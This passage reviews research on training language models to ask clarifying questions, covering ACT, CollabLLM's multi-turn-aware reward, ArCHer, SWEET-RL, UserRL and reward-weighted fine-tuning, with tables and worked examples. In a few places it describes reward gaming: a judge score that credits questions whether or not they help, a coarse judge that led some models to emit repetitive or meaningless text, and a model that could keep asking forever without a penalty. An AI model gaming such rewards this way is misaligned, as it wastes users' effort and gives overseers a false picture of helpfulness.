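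During training, the program also samples a reply from the current model and classifies it as a question or an answer. If this classification contradicts the label, the reply immediately becomes the new losing example. If it matches, the program simulates the rest of the conversation, with a prompted model playing the user, until the model being trained gives an answer. The conversation becomes the winning example if that answer is close enough to the recorded one, and the losing example otherwise. DPO then updates the model being trained.

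ACT counts the final result only if the model first chose the labeled action. A guess loses when the label is "clarify", even if it is correct, and a question loses when the label is "answer", even if the reply would have corrected a wrong answer. Double-turn preferences have no such labels, so they can reward either action. The labels make ACT less likely to teach the unnecessary questions that AmbigQA rewarded, but they also make it dependent on the annotators' judgment of when a question was needed. Chen and colleagues call this dependence their biggest limitation, since crowdsourced labels are often noisy.

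Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, was trained on small samples from PACIFIC, the set of questions about company reports. With 50 conversations, ACT raised macro F1 for choosing whether to ask or answer to 82.2, from 69.0 under supervised training. Macro F1 gives the scores for asking and answering equal weight, so a model can't do well by always answering. With 250 conversations the difference was smaller, with ACT at 89.6 and supervised training at 86.9.

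The results on Abg-CoQA's reading questions were weaker. The ordinary DPO baseline had an accuracy of 88.0% and a macro F1 of 46.8, exactly what a model that never asked would get if 12% of the items needed a question. After 250 conversations, ACT had moved only slightly away from never asking, with an accuracy of 86.2% and a macro F1 of 53.3.

Chen and colleagues tested what the simulated exchange contributed by removing parts of the method in turn, using 50 PACIFIC conversations. The final column shows how much the model's answer overlapped with the correct one after the model had asked a question.

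| Version of ACT | Choice of action (macro F1) | Answer after a question (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions in the pairs | 63.2 | 32.8 |
| Labeled actions, no sampling from the current model | 74.8 | 40.5 |
| With sampling, no simulated conversation | 81.4 | 50.1 |
| Full method | 82.2 | 57.2 |

Simulating the rest of the conversation barely changed whether the model asked or answered, but it improved the answers that followed a question by 7.1 points. Training on labels and samples from the current model had already taught it, for the most part, when to ask.

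Later results on PACIFIC also separate the two skills. In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with ordinary supervised learning. Before training, the models almost never asked when they should have. Afterwards they asked on 68% and 71% of ambiguous turns, but when they asked, they reached the right final answer only 28% and 18% of the time. Su and Healey conclude that using the reply is the main difficulty. However, their figures don't fully separate failures to use the reply from poor questions, because the simulated user replied "irrelevant" whenever the model's question didn't match the recorded one.

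### Limits of a single exchange

Zhang and colleagues got their best results using separate models for asking and answering, which kept differences in answering skill from affecting the comparison between questions. A chat assistant normally has to do both. When they merged the two models by averaging the changes that training had made to their weights, F1 fell from 36.5 to 34.6 on Llama 3 and from 32.8 to 28.7 on Llama 2. The merged models still scored higher than direct answers.

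Short factual answers are easy to score because a program can check whether two dates match. They also produce some odd simulated users. One training source lists the weight of a 2004 Chevrolet Cavalier in kilograms and in pounds as two separate answers, so asking about units could satisfy more simulated users than giving the weight. One answer giving both would serve everyone better, but the method cannot credit it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that listing several answers, or declining to answer, may sometimes be better than asking. Matching is also little help in scoring an essay or a travel plan.

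The conversation also ends with the model's answer, right or wrong. Other simulated users can object. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), the user checks the answer against a list of preferences, points out any that it violates and asks for another try. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the user can send a one-sentence correction if the model answers the wrong meaning of the question. A wrong guess does less harm when the user can correct it. With two equally likely meanings, a model that guesses and then accepts a correction needs 1.5 turns on average, while one that asks first always needs two. This assumes the user notices the mistake, which is easier with the wrong queen than with a subtly wrong figure.

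The earlier example of eight jackets showed that scoring after one exchange undervalues a question that prepares for later ones. It can also give a good first question and a poor one the same score. Asking whether the jacket is red leaves four candidates whatever the reply, while asking whether it is the red striped one on the left usually leaves seven, so the first question is the better start to a longer conversation. But if the model must answer right after the reply, it can name only one jacket for "yes" and one for "no", so either question satisfies two of the eight simulated users and scores 0.25.

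## How can a reply be scored by several simulated turns ahead?

Simulating a second exchange gives the two questions about the eight jackets different scores. If the model can ask one more question before it answers, it can satisfy four of the eight simulated users by starting with "Is it red?" but only three by starting with "Is it the red striped one on the left?" Wu and colleagues introduced multi-turn-aware rewards with CollabLLM, a method that looks a few exchanges ahead in this way. The reply it scores can be a question, a draft, a suggestion or a mixture, and the task can be as open-ended as writing an article.

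### The reward

The score for a conversation *c* with a user whose hidden intent is *g* has three parts:

R(*c* | *g*) = *S*(*c*, *g*) − min(λ*n*, 1) + *J*(*c*).

*S* is task success. A program extracts the final solution from the conversation and compares it with a reference. For code, *S* depends on whether the solution passes its tests, and for math on whether the answer is correct. For articles, it is BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences the text shares with a reference. The middle term is a length penalty, capped at 1, where *n* is the number of tokens the user reads and writes and λ is the penalty per token. *J* is a score from 0 to 1 that a language model judge gives for interactivity.

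Wu and colleagues set λ, the penalty per token, at 0.0005 for code and math. A coding conversation that takes 800 tokens, ends in working code and gets 0.5 from the judge would score 1 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.1. One that takes 1,200 tokens, ends in broken code and gets the same 0.5 would score −0.1. They set λ at 0.0001 for articles, which are long enough that a higher value would push many conversations to the cap.

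In math, the cap can remove the incentive to shorten conversations. At 0.0005 per token, the penalty reaches its cap of 1 after 2,000 tokens. In testing, the model's own messages averaged 3,400 tokens per math conversation before training and about 2,400 after it, so both lengths would receive the same penalty. Training conversations may have been shorter, since the simulation cuts them off.

The judge's score rewards questions directly, because the judge is instructed to give the top mark only to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions" and is very engaging. A question can therefore raise the reward even if the user's answer never improves the code or the article. The length penalty does little to offset this. In a coding task, a 20-token question with a 20-token answer lowers the reward by 0.02, a fifth of the penalty per question in the jacket example. A 400-token draft lowers it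 by 0.2.

The balance between the parts of the reward matters most for articles, where BLEU changes little. Between the untrained model and the best-known trained version, BLEU rose by 0.046 on a scale from 0 to 1, the length penalty fell by 0.049, and the judge's interactivity score rose by 0.46. If training added the three parts on these scales, the judge's score accounted for more than 80% of the gain in reward. It may have counted for less, because the average training score for preferred article replies was only 0.312, lower than such a sum would suggest.

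### The window and the simulated user

CollabLLM estimates a reply's multi-turn-aware reward by averaging R over three rollouts. Each rollout runs for at most *w* further exchanges, each made up of one user message and one model reply. Wu and colleagues trained with *w* = 2, so the simulation stops after two exchanges, whether or not the task is finished, and the program scores the conversation up to that point.

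Limiting how far ahead to simulate reduces the number of simulated exchanges slightly in short conversations and greatly in long ones. In a five-turn conversation, simulating once from every turn to the end takes 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 further exchanges, while simulating at most two exchanges ahead takes 7. In a 20-turn conversation, the figures are 190 and 37.

The limit also leaves out benefits that come later. With eight jackets, the model needs three answers to be certain. After its first question, a window of two lets it ask its second and third questions, but the rollout ends before it can name a jacket. Guessing after two answers would score better within the window, even though the benefit of the third question would outweigh the extra turn if the rollout ran one exchange longer.

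GPT-4o-mini plays the user. When the task is to write an article, its prompt contains the conversation so far, a description of the task and the finished article the user is supposed to want. Its instructions are to put in little effort, start with vague demands and make occasional mistakes, such as "climate chnge" or giving the year as 2099. It must also reflect the user's level of knowledge and avoid copying the finished article into the chat. Before each message, it writes down the assistant's current solution and considers how that differs from the goal. It ends the chat when it is satisfied or decides that the assistant can't help further. Few real users have a finished article to compare with, which is one of several reasons to doubt that simulated users represent real users well.

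### From scores to a trained model

The first stage of training uses conversations prepared in advance. GPT-4o plays the assistant and writes several replies at each turn. The program scores each reply by simulating the turns that follow it, then marks a high-scoring reply as chosen and a lower-scoring one as rejected. To keep the conversation natural, the program continues it with the first exchange simulated after the chosen reply.

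This produced 500 conversations per task type, each about five turns long. The researchers used them to train Llama 3.1 8B. They trained one version on the chosen replies with supervised fine-tuning, and another on pairs of chosen and rejected replies with DPO. Neither method needs a separate reward model, because the simulation supplies the scores.

In the second stage, the model takes part in the simulation. The version trained with DPO goes through another round of DPO on new pairs, which Wu and colleagues call online DPO. The supervised version continues with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes replies more likely when they score better than expected while limiting how much each update can change the model.

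The second stage, online training, also changes whose abilities the scores reflect. In the prepared conversations, GPT-4o asks the question and uses the answer. Online training scores a question by what the 8-billion-parameter model does next. A question that helps GPT-4o write correct code may be less useful to a smaller model that can't do much with the reply. The online DPO model did slightly better than the offline one on all three tasks, though it also had more training.

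### One request under four kinds of reward

In the coding request mentioned earlier, the user wanted a Python function named `task_func` that splits a text file into words using NLTK, a language-processing library.

One reply immediately gave a function that converted the text to lower case and removed punctuation and stopwords (common words such as "the"). The user had not asked for any of these changes. The simulated user later objected, but the final code was still wrong because its output was missing words.

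The other reply asked which version of NLTK the user had, which tokenizer to use and whether the function should handle errors. It also said it was assuming that punctuation should stay, and invited the user to correct this. The user didn't know the version, wanted the basic word tokenizer and simple error handling, and agreed about the punctuation. The resulting function passed all its tests.

| What the reward measures | Which reply scores higher |
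|---|---|
| Helpfulness of the reply, according to a judge | The immediate function |
| Task success of the reply alone | Neither, since both get zero |
| Task success, length and interactivity, with no simulated future | The questions, slightly |
| The same three parts after one to three simulated exchanges | The questions, by a wide margin, especially after two or three |

In the third row, the reply that asks questions scores higher even before they are answered, because it is shorter and the judge rates it as more interactive. The working code appears only in the simulated exchanges.

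The reply asked for the NLTK version, which made no difference to the code and which the user couldn't supply anyway. Because CollabLLM scores the whole reply, that question received the same reward as the useful ones. Training could discourage it only by comparing this reply with a similar one that left it out, and the effect of saving a few tokens would be hard to detect among the other differences between rollouts.

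### Results with simulated users

The tests used 100 articles from the website Medium, 600 coding problems from BigCodeBench and 200 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. GPT-4o-mini again played the user. Wu and colleagues compared the trained models with the original Llama, both with and without a long prompt to ask clarifying questions and keep the exchange efficient. A judge scored interactivity, here out of 100.

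| Model | Articles (BLEU) | Code (pass rate, %) | Math (accuracy, %) | Interactivity (articles / code / math) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 46.0 / 22.0 / 44.0 |
| Llama, prompted to ask | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 62.0 / 33.7 / 46.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.2 | 11.7 | 13.5 | 68.0 / 42.0 / 58.0 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 | 78.0 / 40.7 / 52.0 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 12.3 | 15.5 | 82.0 / 46.7 / 50.0 |
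| Online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 92.0 / 52.0 / 60.0 |

CollabLLM's reported headline improvement of 18.5% in task performance is the average of three relative gains by online DPO over the prompted Llama: 5.1% for articles, 18.2% for code and 32.0% for math. In absolute terms, online DPO added 1.8 BLEU points for articles, 2 percentage points for code and 4 for math. The relative gain for math is large because the baseline was low. The trained model solved 33 of 200 problems, while the prompted Llama solved 25.

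A difference of eight problems could be chance. If the two results were independent samples, the 95% margin of error would be about 7 points on the 4-point math gain and nearly 4 on the 2-point coding gain. Both models attempted the same problems, which probably narrows those margins somewhat. All four trained models also beat the prompted one on all three tasks, which makes luck a less likely explanation. But the gains are small, and for articles the prompt alone raised BLEU by 2.8 points over the original Llama, while online DPO added less than that.

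The other headline figure, a 46.3% gain in interactivity, mixes two baselines. For articles and code it compares online DPO with the prompted Llama, but for math it uses the original Llama, which scored 2 points lower. With the prompted Llama as the baseline for all three, the gain is 44.4%. This is still much larger than the gain in task success, which isn't surprising, since the training reward included a judge's score for interactivity, while task success measured only whether the result was right.

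Conversations also became shorter. The model trained with online DPO used 8% fewer tokens than the prompted Llama on articles, 13% fewer on code and 18% fewer on math, so its higher interactivity scores did not come from longer conversations.

PPO did better than online DPO on articles and code but worse on math. Wu and colleagues also tested the coding model, without further training, on reading questions from Abg-CoQA. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for the original Llama, but it also asked more often when the question was clear.

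### Does looking further ahead help?

The main comparison can't show this because the prompted Llama had no training, and training with any sensible reward might have improved on it. Wu and colleagues therefore trained models on the article task with six different rewards. Three scored only the immediate reply: the judge's helpfulness score, BLEU alone, and the full formula with no simulated future (*w* = 0). The other three used the full formula with windows of one, two and three exchanges.

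Looking ahead generally produced better articles, shorter conversations and higher interactivity. Wu and colleagues chose *w* = 2 as a compromise between these gains and the extra computation that longer simulations need. But the BLEU scores of all six models fell between 36.5 and 37.3, and with 100 test articles, a spread of 0.8 points is weak evidence of which reward is best. The models differed more in length, from about 1,840 to 2,190 tokens per conversation, and in interactivity, from 0.54 to 0.70.

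Article writing is also an easy test for next-turn rewards. A first draft that guesses what the user wants still shares some word sequences with the goal article, so immediate BLEU can separate good drafts from bad ones. In coding, a wrong guess and a question both score zero for success, as in the tokenizer example, so simulated exchanges should add more. Repeating the six-way comparison on code would better test whether simulating later turns helps.

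### The study with 201 people

Wu and colleagues recruited 201 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to write a document with an assistant. Each worker was randomly assigned a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement, chose a topic, and wrote notes answering at least six questions about it. The worker then chatted for at least eight turns with the original Llama, the prompted Llama or CollabLLM, without knowing which. Workers rated the interaction every three turns, and at the end they rated the document and the whole conversation from 1 to 10.

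CollabLLM's documents received an average rating of 8.50. In a later account of the study for Microsoft, Wu and colleagues reported that CollabLLM beat the better of the two baselines by 0.12 points for the document and 0.14 for the interaction. Among CollabLLM users, 56.9% rated their document 9 or 10, compared with 39.3% of original Llama users. The much more striking 17.6% rise reported in user satisfaction matches this gap, so it is a percentage-point difference in the share of top ratings.

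The published percentages are consistent with groups of 58 people for CollabLLM and 61 for the original Llama. With groups that small, the 95% margin of error on the 17.6-point difference is about 18 points, so the evidence for it is borderline. The evidence for a difference in engagement is a little stronger, as 63.8% of CollabLLM's users found it highly engaging, compared with 42.6% for the original Llama.

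CollabLLM's users also finished 10.4% sooner than those with the original Llama and 15.6% sooner than those with the prompted Llama. The 10.4% reduction was 129 seconds, which implies sessions of roughly 18.5 minutes instead of 21.

The original Llama's ratings fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while those of CollabLLM and the prompted Llama rose. One worker complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". A user of the prompted model said it kept asking the same questions. Users praised CollabLLM for raising points they hadn't considered and for helping them work on one part of a story at a time. On the project's website, Wu and colleagues quote a user who had expected a quick summary, got questions instead, and felt that the questions left less editing to do.

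Some people also complained about CollabLLM. One said it knew too little about a recent sporting event and "asked me to repeat information I had already given it". Others found its writing bland or had to do extra work to make the document personal.

Some features of the study favored an assistant that asks. Workers were instructed to keep their notes to themselves at first, share them gradually, and make a genuine effort to answer the assistant's questions. The simulated user was similarly prompted to start with vague demands. A user who would normally paste in all their notes would have less need of questions, and one in a hurry might ignore them. The eight-turn minimum also kept any assistant from saving time by finishing the document in two or three turns.

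Even so, this is better evidence than another simulated test. Real people had to read the questions and think of answers, and they still finished sooner and gave somewhat higher ratings.

### Is it a causal effect?

Wu and colleagues describe their reward as a measure of a reply's causal effect on the rest of the conversation. Recorded conversations can't show this effect directly. For example, assistants may ask more questions when a request is hard, and hard requests fail more often. Questions would then be associated with failure even if each one helped.

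Simulation avoids this problem by testing different replies at the same point in a conversation. The program inserts one reply, lets the simulated user and the model continue, then returns to that point and inserts another. Because the history and the user's hidden intent are identical, any consistent difference between the results comes from the reply. This is a proper experiment within the simulation, and in that sense the claim is right.

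The reward for one reply is the expected result after that reply, and it could be high simply because the task is easy. The reply's effect is instead the difference between its reward and the reward of another reply made at the same point. DPO uses this difference when it compares a chosen reply with a rejected one, and GRPO uses it when it subtracts the group average.

The paper's appendix connects the reward to front-door adjustment, a way of estimating causal effects from observed data when some unmeasured factor influences both the cause and the outcome. This connection seems unnecessary because the program picks the reply in the simulation, so there is no such factor to adjust for. The formula in the appendix is just the average score of the conversations that can follow from a given history.

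The measured effect also depends on the simulated user (GPT-4o-mini), the assistant that writes the later replies, the limit of two more exchanges, and a score that includes a judge's opinion. If real users respond differently to a question, the effect on them will be different, however carefully the program compares rollouts.

Wu and colleagues contrast their method with training on the scores of whole conversations, which they call correlational. This criticism is fair for training on old logs, but less so when the model generates new conversations during training, because its replies to the same request then vary at random and good replies lead to better scores on average. CollabLLM's advantage in that setting is that it compares alternative replies from the same point in a conversation, so earlier turns can't add to the differences between them.

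### What rollouts cost

That comparison takes a lot of simulated conversation. Scoring one candidate with three rollouts of two exchanges each takes up to six messages from the simulated user and six more replies from the assistant. The prepared data for the three tasks contain 7,457 turns. Scoring just two candidates at each turn would take up to about 89,000 simulated user messages and as many assistant replies, and the judge would have to read about 45,000 conversations. These totals cover only 1,500 training conversations, and online training adds to them.

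Three rollouts give only a rough estimate of a reply's score. Suppose that asking a question leads to success in 70% of continuations and guessing leads to success in 50%, and that the score ignores length and interactivity. With three rollouts each, the question gets the higher average 54% of the time, ties 28% of the time and gets the lower average 17% of the time. With 30 rollouts each, it would get the lower average only about 4% of the time, but this would take ten times the compute.

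Choosing the higher score also creates apparent differences between replies that are equally good. If two replies each succeed in half of their continuations and the program averages three rollouts of each, the higher average will exceed the lower by 0.31 on average. In the math data, chosen replies scored 0.863 on average and rejected ones 0.547, a gap of 0.32. Models trained on the math rankings improved, which suggests the rankings weren't random, but we can't tell from the gap how often they were right.

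This kind of noise partly cancels out over thousands of comparisons, because chance doesn't consistently raise the scores of any one kind of reply, but a real advantage does.

*Recipe* (2025) is a public implementation written by Haiquan Chen and Shirley Wu for the open-source training library verl. It samples several replies to each prompt and has a model such as GPT or Claude play the user. It then averages the scores over repeated rollouts and updates the model being trained with GRPO. The number of repeats and the maximum number of user turns are settings. With eight replies per prompt, three repeats and two user turns, each prompt would need up to 48 messages from the simulated user and 24 scored conversations.

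GRPO exaggerates noise in the scores because it divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four equally good replies happen to average 1/3, 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3 over three rollouts. The group mean is 1/2 and the standard deviation is 1/6, so two replies receive an advantage of +1 and two receive −1. More rollouts per reply wouldn't shrink those advantages when the replies are equally good, but when some replies are better, they would make those replies more likely to receive the positive advantages.

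The recipe's example for math gives accuracy and interactivity each a weight of 1 and subtracts 0.0001 per token. This length penalty is a fifth of the one Wu and colleagues used for math, so extra questions lower the score even less. Users can change the weights or replace accuracy with another measure, such as BLEU for articles.

The simulated user and the judge usually run on outside services that limit simultaneous requests. Volcano Engine Developer Services' *How CollabLLM Redefines LLM Collaboration with Multi‑Turn Training*, an account of running the recipe, describes spreading out the scoring by judging each conversation as it finishes instead of waiting for the whole batch. The developers also found that a coarse judge's score led some models to produce repetitive or meaningless text. More detailed criteria, which averaged separate marks for understanding the user, asking for clarification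 and making helpful suggestions, helped the judge tell replies apart. A third of the interactivity score therefore depends on clarification, whether or not the user's answer improves the result.

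## What does reinforcement learning over whole conversations add?

CollabLLM scores a reply based on the few exchanges that follow it. A policy can also hold complete conversations with a simulated user and learn from all of its own turns, which is how researchers trained spoken-dialogue systems from about 2000. In *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies*, Levin and colleagues (2000) treated a dialogue as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action has a cost or reward and leads to a new state. They fitted a simulated user to data and ran a reinforcement learning algorithm against it on an air-travel task. They report that the system learned to behave much like one that several research groups had designed by hand. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (2011, first published in a journal in 2002) instead used a limited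 number of dialogues with real people. Its NJFun system tried different choices on its users, and the researchers then modeled the users' reactions and redeployed the system with the best policy under that model. Simulation became the predominant way to learn dialogue strategies, according to *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023). Those early systems mostly collected set pieces of information, such as a destination and a date, so they could choose from a short list of actions, whereas a language model also has to write its questions.

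### Complete conversations instead of single replies

CollabLLM uses its rollouts only to score replies. Suppose it compares two candidate replies at each turn of a five-turn conversation, with three rollouts of two exchanges for each candidate. The model then writes up to 60 further replies, which produce five preference pairs. With reinforcement learning over whole conversations, four five-turn conversations take 20 replies, and the model can train on all 20.

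Training on complete conversations also removes the cut-off two exchanges ahead. The conversation continues until the model names a jacket, so the third question about the eight jackets can receive credit. The model also practises using the answers and deciding when to stop asking.

The drawback is that complete conversations soon diverge, so a difference in their final scores could come from any turn.

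### The same credit for good and bad questions

In the earlier example with two jackets, asking about the brand was useless, but asking about left or right resolved the ambiguity. Standard GRPO gives every turn in a conversation the same advantage, so the brand question's advantage depends on the other conversations in its group. The return in the table is a conversation's total reward.

| Four attempts at the same request | Returns | Advantages |
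|---|---|---|
| Two ask only about left or right; two ask about the brand first | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| One asks only about left or right; one asks about the brand first; two guess wrong | 0.9, 0.8, −1, −1 | +1.05, +0.95, −1.00, −1.00 |
| All four ask only about left or right | 0.9 each | 0 |
| All four guess wrong | −1 each | 0 |

When every attempt succeeds, GRPO discourages both the useful question and the brand question in the longer conversations. When two attempts end in wrong guesses, it encourages the brand question almost as strongly as the useful one. Over many groups, it encourages the useful question more, because that question also appears in the conversations that score 0.9, but learning this difference takes a lot of data.

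The model learns nothing from a group of attempts with equal returns. This is harmless if all four attempts were good, though it wastes computation. If a model gets the same top return on 98% of attempts, about 92% of its groups of four will have equal returns. It is worse when all four attempts are wrong guesses, because the model gets no correction. If it asks on 5% of its attempts, there is an 81% chance that none of the four contains a question. Researchers therefore usually start with supervised training that teaches the model to ask, then move to reinforcement learning.

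### ArCHer: a critic that judges whole messages

A critic is a second model that predicts how much reward the rest of the conversation will bring, so it can score a turn before the conversation ends. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) trains a critic on whole messages and uses its scores to train the policy that writes them token by token.

The critic estimates *V*(*h*), the expected future reward from history *h*, and *Q*(*h*, *m*), the expected future reward if the model's next message is *m*. The advantage of the message is *Q* − *V*. For example, a policy that always identifies one of eight jackets with three questions has a *V* of 0.7 at the start. After one useful question, only two more are needed, and *V* is 0.8.

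| Next message | *Q* | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A question that halves the list | −0.1 + 0.8 = 0.7 | 0 |
| A question that rules out nothing | −0.1 + 0.7 = 0.6 | −0.1 |
| An immediate guess | −0.75 | −1.45 |

An accurate critic would penalize the wasted question on the turn where it occurs, even if the conversation later succeeds. The useful question gets zero because *V* already accounts for the policy asking it.

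The program trains the critic by comparing *Q*(*h*, *m*) with the immediate reward plus the critic's estimate of *V* after the user replies. Repeating this carries the value of a right answer back through the conversation, one message at a time. The program also reuses old conversations to train the critic, whereas PPO discards its data after each update.

Judging messages instead of tokens reduces the number of steps. A conversation with 20 questions of ten tokens each has 200 token-level steps but 20 message-level steps. Zhou, Zanette and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the error bound for a token-level critic is γ√*L* times the bound for a message-level critic, where *L* is the maximum number of tokens in a message and γ is the discount applied to each later message. With γ = 0.95 and *L* = 64, the factor is 7.6.

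One of the tasks used to test ArCHer was Twenty Questions, in which the model had to find one of 157 words and lost a point for every turn until it did. PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to raise the average return just above −17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. That is a large reduction when every sample needs a simulated user, although −17 is still a poor score when the worst possible score is −20. ArCHer went on to beat the other methods on this task.

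Most of these experiments used GPT-2, a model with about 100 million parameters. The simulated user in Twenty Questions could say only "Yes", "No" or "Invalid Question". Zhou, Zanette and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a version of the game with ten possible words, and it learned faster than GPT-2.

### SWEET-RL: a critic that sees the hidden intent

ArCHer's critic receives only the information available to the policy. If a user wants a Python function and hasn't mentioned empty lists, the critic has to estimate from past conversations whether asking about them will help. With access to the finished function, it could base that judgment on how the code handles empty lists. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives its critic this extra information during training. The policy never receives it, and the critic isn't needed after training.

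The ColBench benchmark includes a programming task in which the model gets a short description of a function and has up to ten rounds to question a simulated user. The user can see the reference code but explains it only in words. The outcome reward is 1 if the model's function passes ten hidden tests and 0 otherwise. The training data are 15,000 recorded conversations between Llama 3.1 8B and a simulated user played by the 70B version.

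The critic learns from pairs of conversations about the same task, one with a higher final reward than the other. It gives each assistant message a score *A*, and training adjusts the scores so that

P(conversation 1 is better) = σ( β × (Σ *A* in conversation 1 − Σ *A* in conversation 2) )

is high when conversation 1 really is the better one. Here σ converts any number into a probability, and β sets how sharply it responds. The labels cover only whole conversations, but over thousands of pairs the critic can match them by giving high scores to the kinds of message that tend to occur in successful conversations.

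The policy then writes 16 candidate messages at each turn of the recorded conversations. The critic ranks them, and DPO trains the policy to prefer a message from the top half over one from the bottom half. This stage needs no new replies from the simulated user.

| Llama 3.1 8B on the programming task | Functions passing all tests (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained, answers immediately | 6.9 |
| Untrained, can question the user | 22.4 |
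| Fine-tuned on successful conversations | 28.2 |
| DPO on pairs of whole conversations | 34.4 |
| SWEET-RL, critic without the reference code | 31.2 |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4 |

SWEET-RL's 6-point gain over ordinary DPO has a sampling error of about 4 points, given 1,000 test tasks. The gain required more than scoring each turn, since the version whose critic couldn't see the reference code did no better than ordinary DPO. GPT-4o also scored 40.4% without any training on the task. SWEET-RL needs a fair amount of data for its critic, and with 3,000 training samples it did worse than ordinary DPO.

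A critic with access to the hidden intent could, in principle, favor lucky guesses. Suppose the user means the jacket on the left, and the critic ranks replies by final reward, which is 1 for "left", 0.9 for a question and −1 for "right". DPO uses only the order, so if the two jackets are equally likely, a guess would rank above the question half the time and below it half the time. The policy would learn no preference for asking, although asking averages 0.9 and guessing averages 0. Lucky guesses are rarer on the programming task, where the untrained model passes all ten tests only 6.9% of the time when it doesn't ask.

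### UserRL: separate scores for turns and conversations

*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps GRPO but changes the scores it receives. It introduces eight interactive tasks, including planning trips, guessing what a user is thinking of, and using tools for a customer. Most of these tasks give rewards during the conversation, for example whenever the user reveals a preference, so the researchers can set the score for each turn separately from the score for the whole conversation.

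Training collapsed when it used the raw rewards for each turn. A question that narrows down the answer often gets no reward itself, because the reward comes only with the right guess. In a group with an average return of 0.5, a question with a reward of 0 is below average, so the model learns to avoid it.

Qian and colleagues tried three other ways to score turns: giving every turn the same score, as ordinary GRPO does; giving each turn the discounted sum of the rewards that followed; and rescaling the raw rewards so that a zero became 0.5. To score whole conversations, they either added up the rewards or discounted the later ones.

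| Turn score | Conversation score | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every turn | Later rewards discounted | 0.565 | 0.527 |
| Discounted rewards that follow | Later rewards discounted | 0.554 | 0.490 |
| Rescaled raw reward | Later rewards discounted | 0.534 | 0.515 |
| Same for every turn | Plain sum | 0.508 | 0.466 |

Discounting the conversation score helped more than any way of distinguishing turns, probably because it breaks ties. The training had no penalty for extra turns, so a plain sum gives the same score to a model that finds the answer on turn 3 and one that finds it on turn 6. With a discount of 0.9 per turn, the scores become 0.81 and 0.59, so the model can learn from differences within a group of successful conversations. The discount also slightly penalizes each question.

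Scoring a turn by the rewards that follow it doesn't identify the useful questions. If the model asks a useful question about left or right, then asks about the brand, and then answers correctly, the brand question gets 0.9 and the left-or-right question gets 0.81, only because the brand question came later. Qian and colleagues suggest that better turn scores would have to reflect what each turn contributes in its context, and information-gain rewards are one attempt to do that.

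The averages are a poor measure of how well the models ask clarifying questions, because trip planning makes up 471 of the 1,010 test items. One task, which has only 40 items and which the models never saw in training, consists entirely of asking clarifying questions about a vague request. On this task, the best 4B version scored 1.81, compared with 1.74 for the untrained model and 1.83 for an untrained model eight times the size. The version trained on plain sums scored 1.72, slightly worse than with no training.

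The models also needed supervised training first, on conversations in which GPT-4o played both sides. Without it, their scores leveled off early. This may be because no attempt in some groups contained a useful question, though the models may also have struggled with the tasks' tool format.

### Learning from recorded conversations

Generating new conversations after every update is expensive. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, record conversations once, score each one, and then fine-tune the model on its own side of them. The better the conversation, the more it counts. The training objective is the average over recorded conversations of

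*r* × Σ log π(*mₜ* | *hₜ*),

where *r* is the reward for the whole conversation and π(*mₜ* | *hₜ*) is the probability that the model would write message *mₜ* after history *hₜ*. STaR-GATE's fine-tuning is similar, except that it keeps the best conversations at full weight and drops the others.

The objective follows from the inequality *u* ≥ 1 + log *u*. Let *u* be how many times more likely a conversation is under the new policy than under the one used to record it. The new policy's expected reward is the average of *r* × *u* over the recordings. Replacing *u* with 1 + log *u* gives a lower bound, so the expected reward is at least as high as the value to which training raises the bound. The two are equal at *u* = 1, but the bound becomes looser as the new policy moves away from the one used for the recordings. For example, when a conversation becomes three times as likely, the bound uses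 a factor of only about 2.1.

Raw rewards also give a weak training signal when they are close together. If three conversations about a task score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, training pushes the model toward all three almost equally. A variant called SWiFt subtracts the task's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the weights become +1, 0 and −1. This is much like GRPO's advantage and has the same weakness, because every message in a conversation gets the same weight.

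SWiFt had the highest accuracy in 7 of 12 experiments. When the models were told to write out their reasoning first, SWiFt scored 79.9% on a set of science questions called ARC, and a version of STaR-GATE scored 69.9%. Without that instruction, STaR-GATE scored slightly higher, 79.7% to 77.8%. These results show that the weighting can work, but the experiments barely tested clarification, because the simulated user had no hidden intent and followed a script, asking the model to solve a problem, then to think harder, then to give a final answer. Mukherjee and colleagues did not compare their method with PPO or GRPO.

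They also warn that the reward has to fall as a conversation gets longer. If every answer makes success a little more likely and asking carries no penalty, a model that can choose when to stop could keep asking forever.

### A game with a known number of questions

In the experiments so far, nobody knew how many questions each conversation needed, so it is hard to tell whether a model stopped asking too early or too late. Khebour and Krishnaswamy designed their test so that they would know this number. They built it from SIMMC 2.1, a collection of shopping dialogues set in stores shown in images, and used it to compare GRPO and ArCHer with imitation and with their own method, BACE.

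Each episode starts when a shopper refers to an item. The model sees the dialogue and a list of the items the shopper could mean, with their brands, prices, ratings, sizes and positions, but not their colors or patterns. It can name an item or ask about one attribute at a time, with a limit of three questions and a penalty of 0.1 for each. An oracle with access to the right item counts the questions needed by repeatedly choosing the attribute that best splits the remaining items. Of the test episodes, 1,701 need no question, 550 need one and 184 need two. The other 48 need three or more, or can't be settled with the available attributes.

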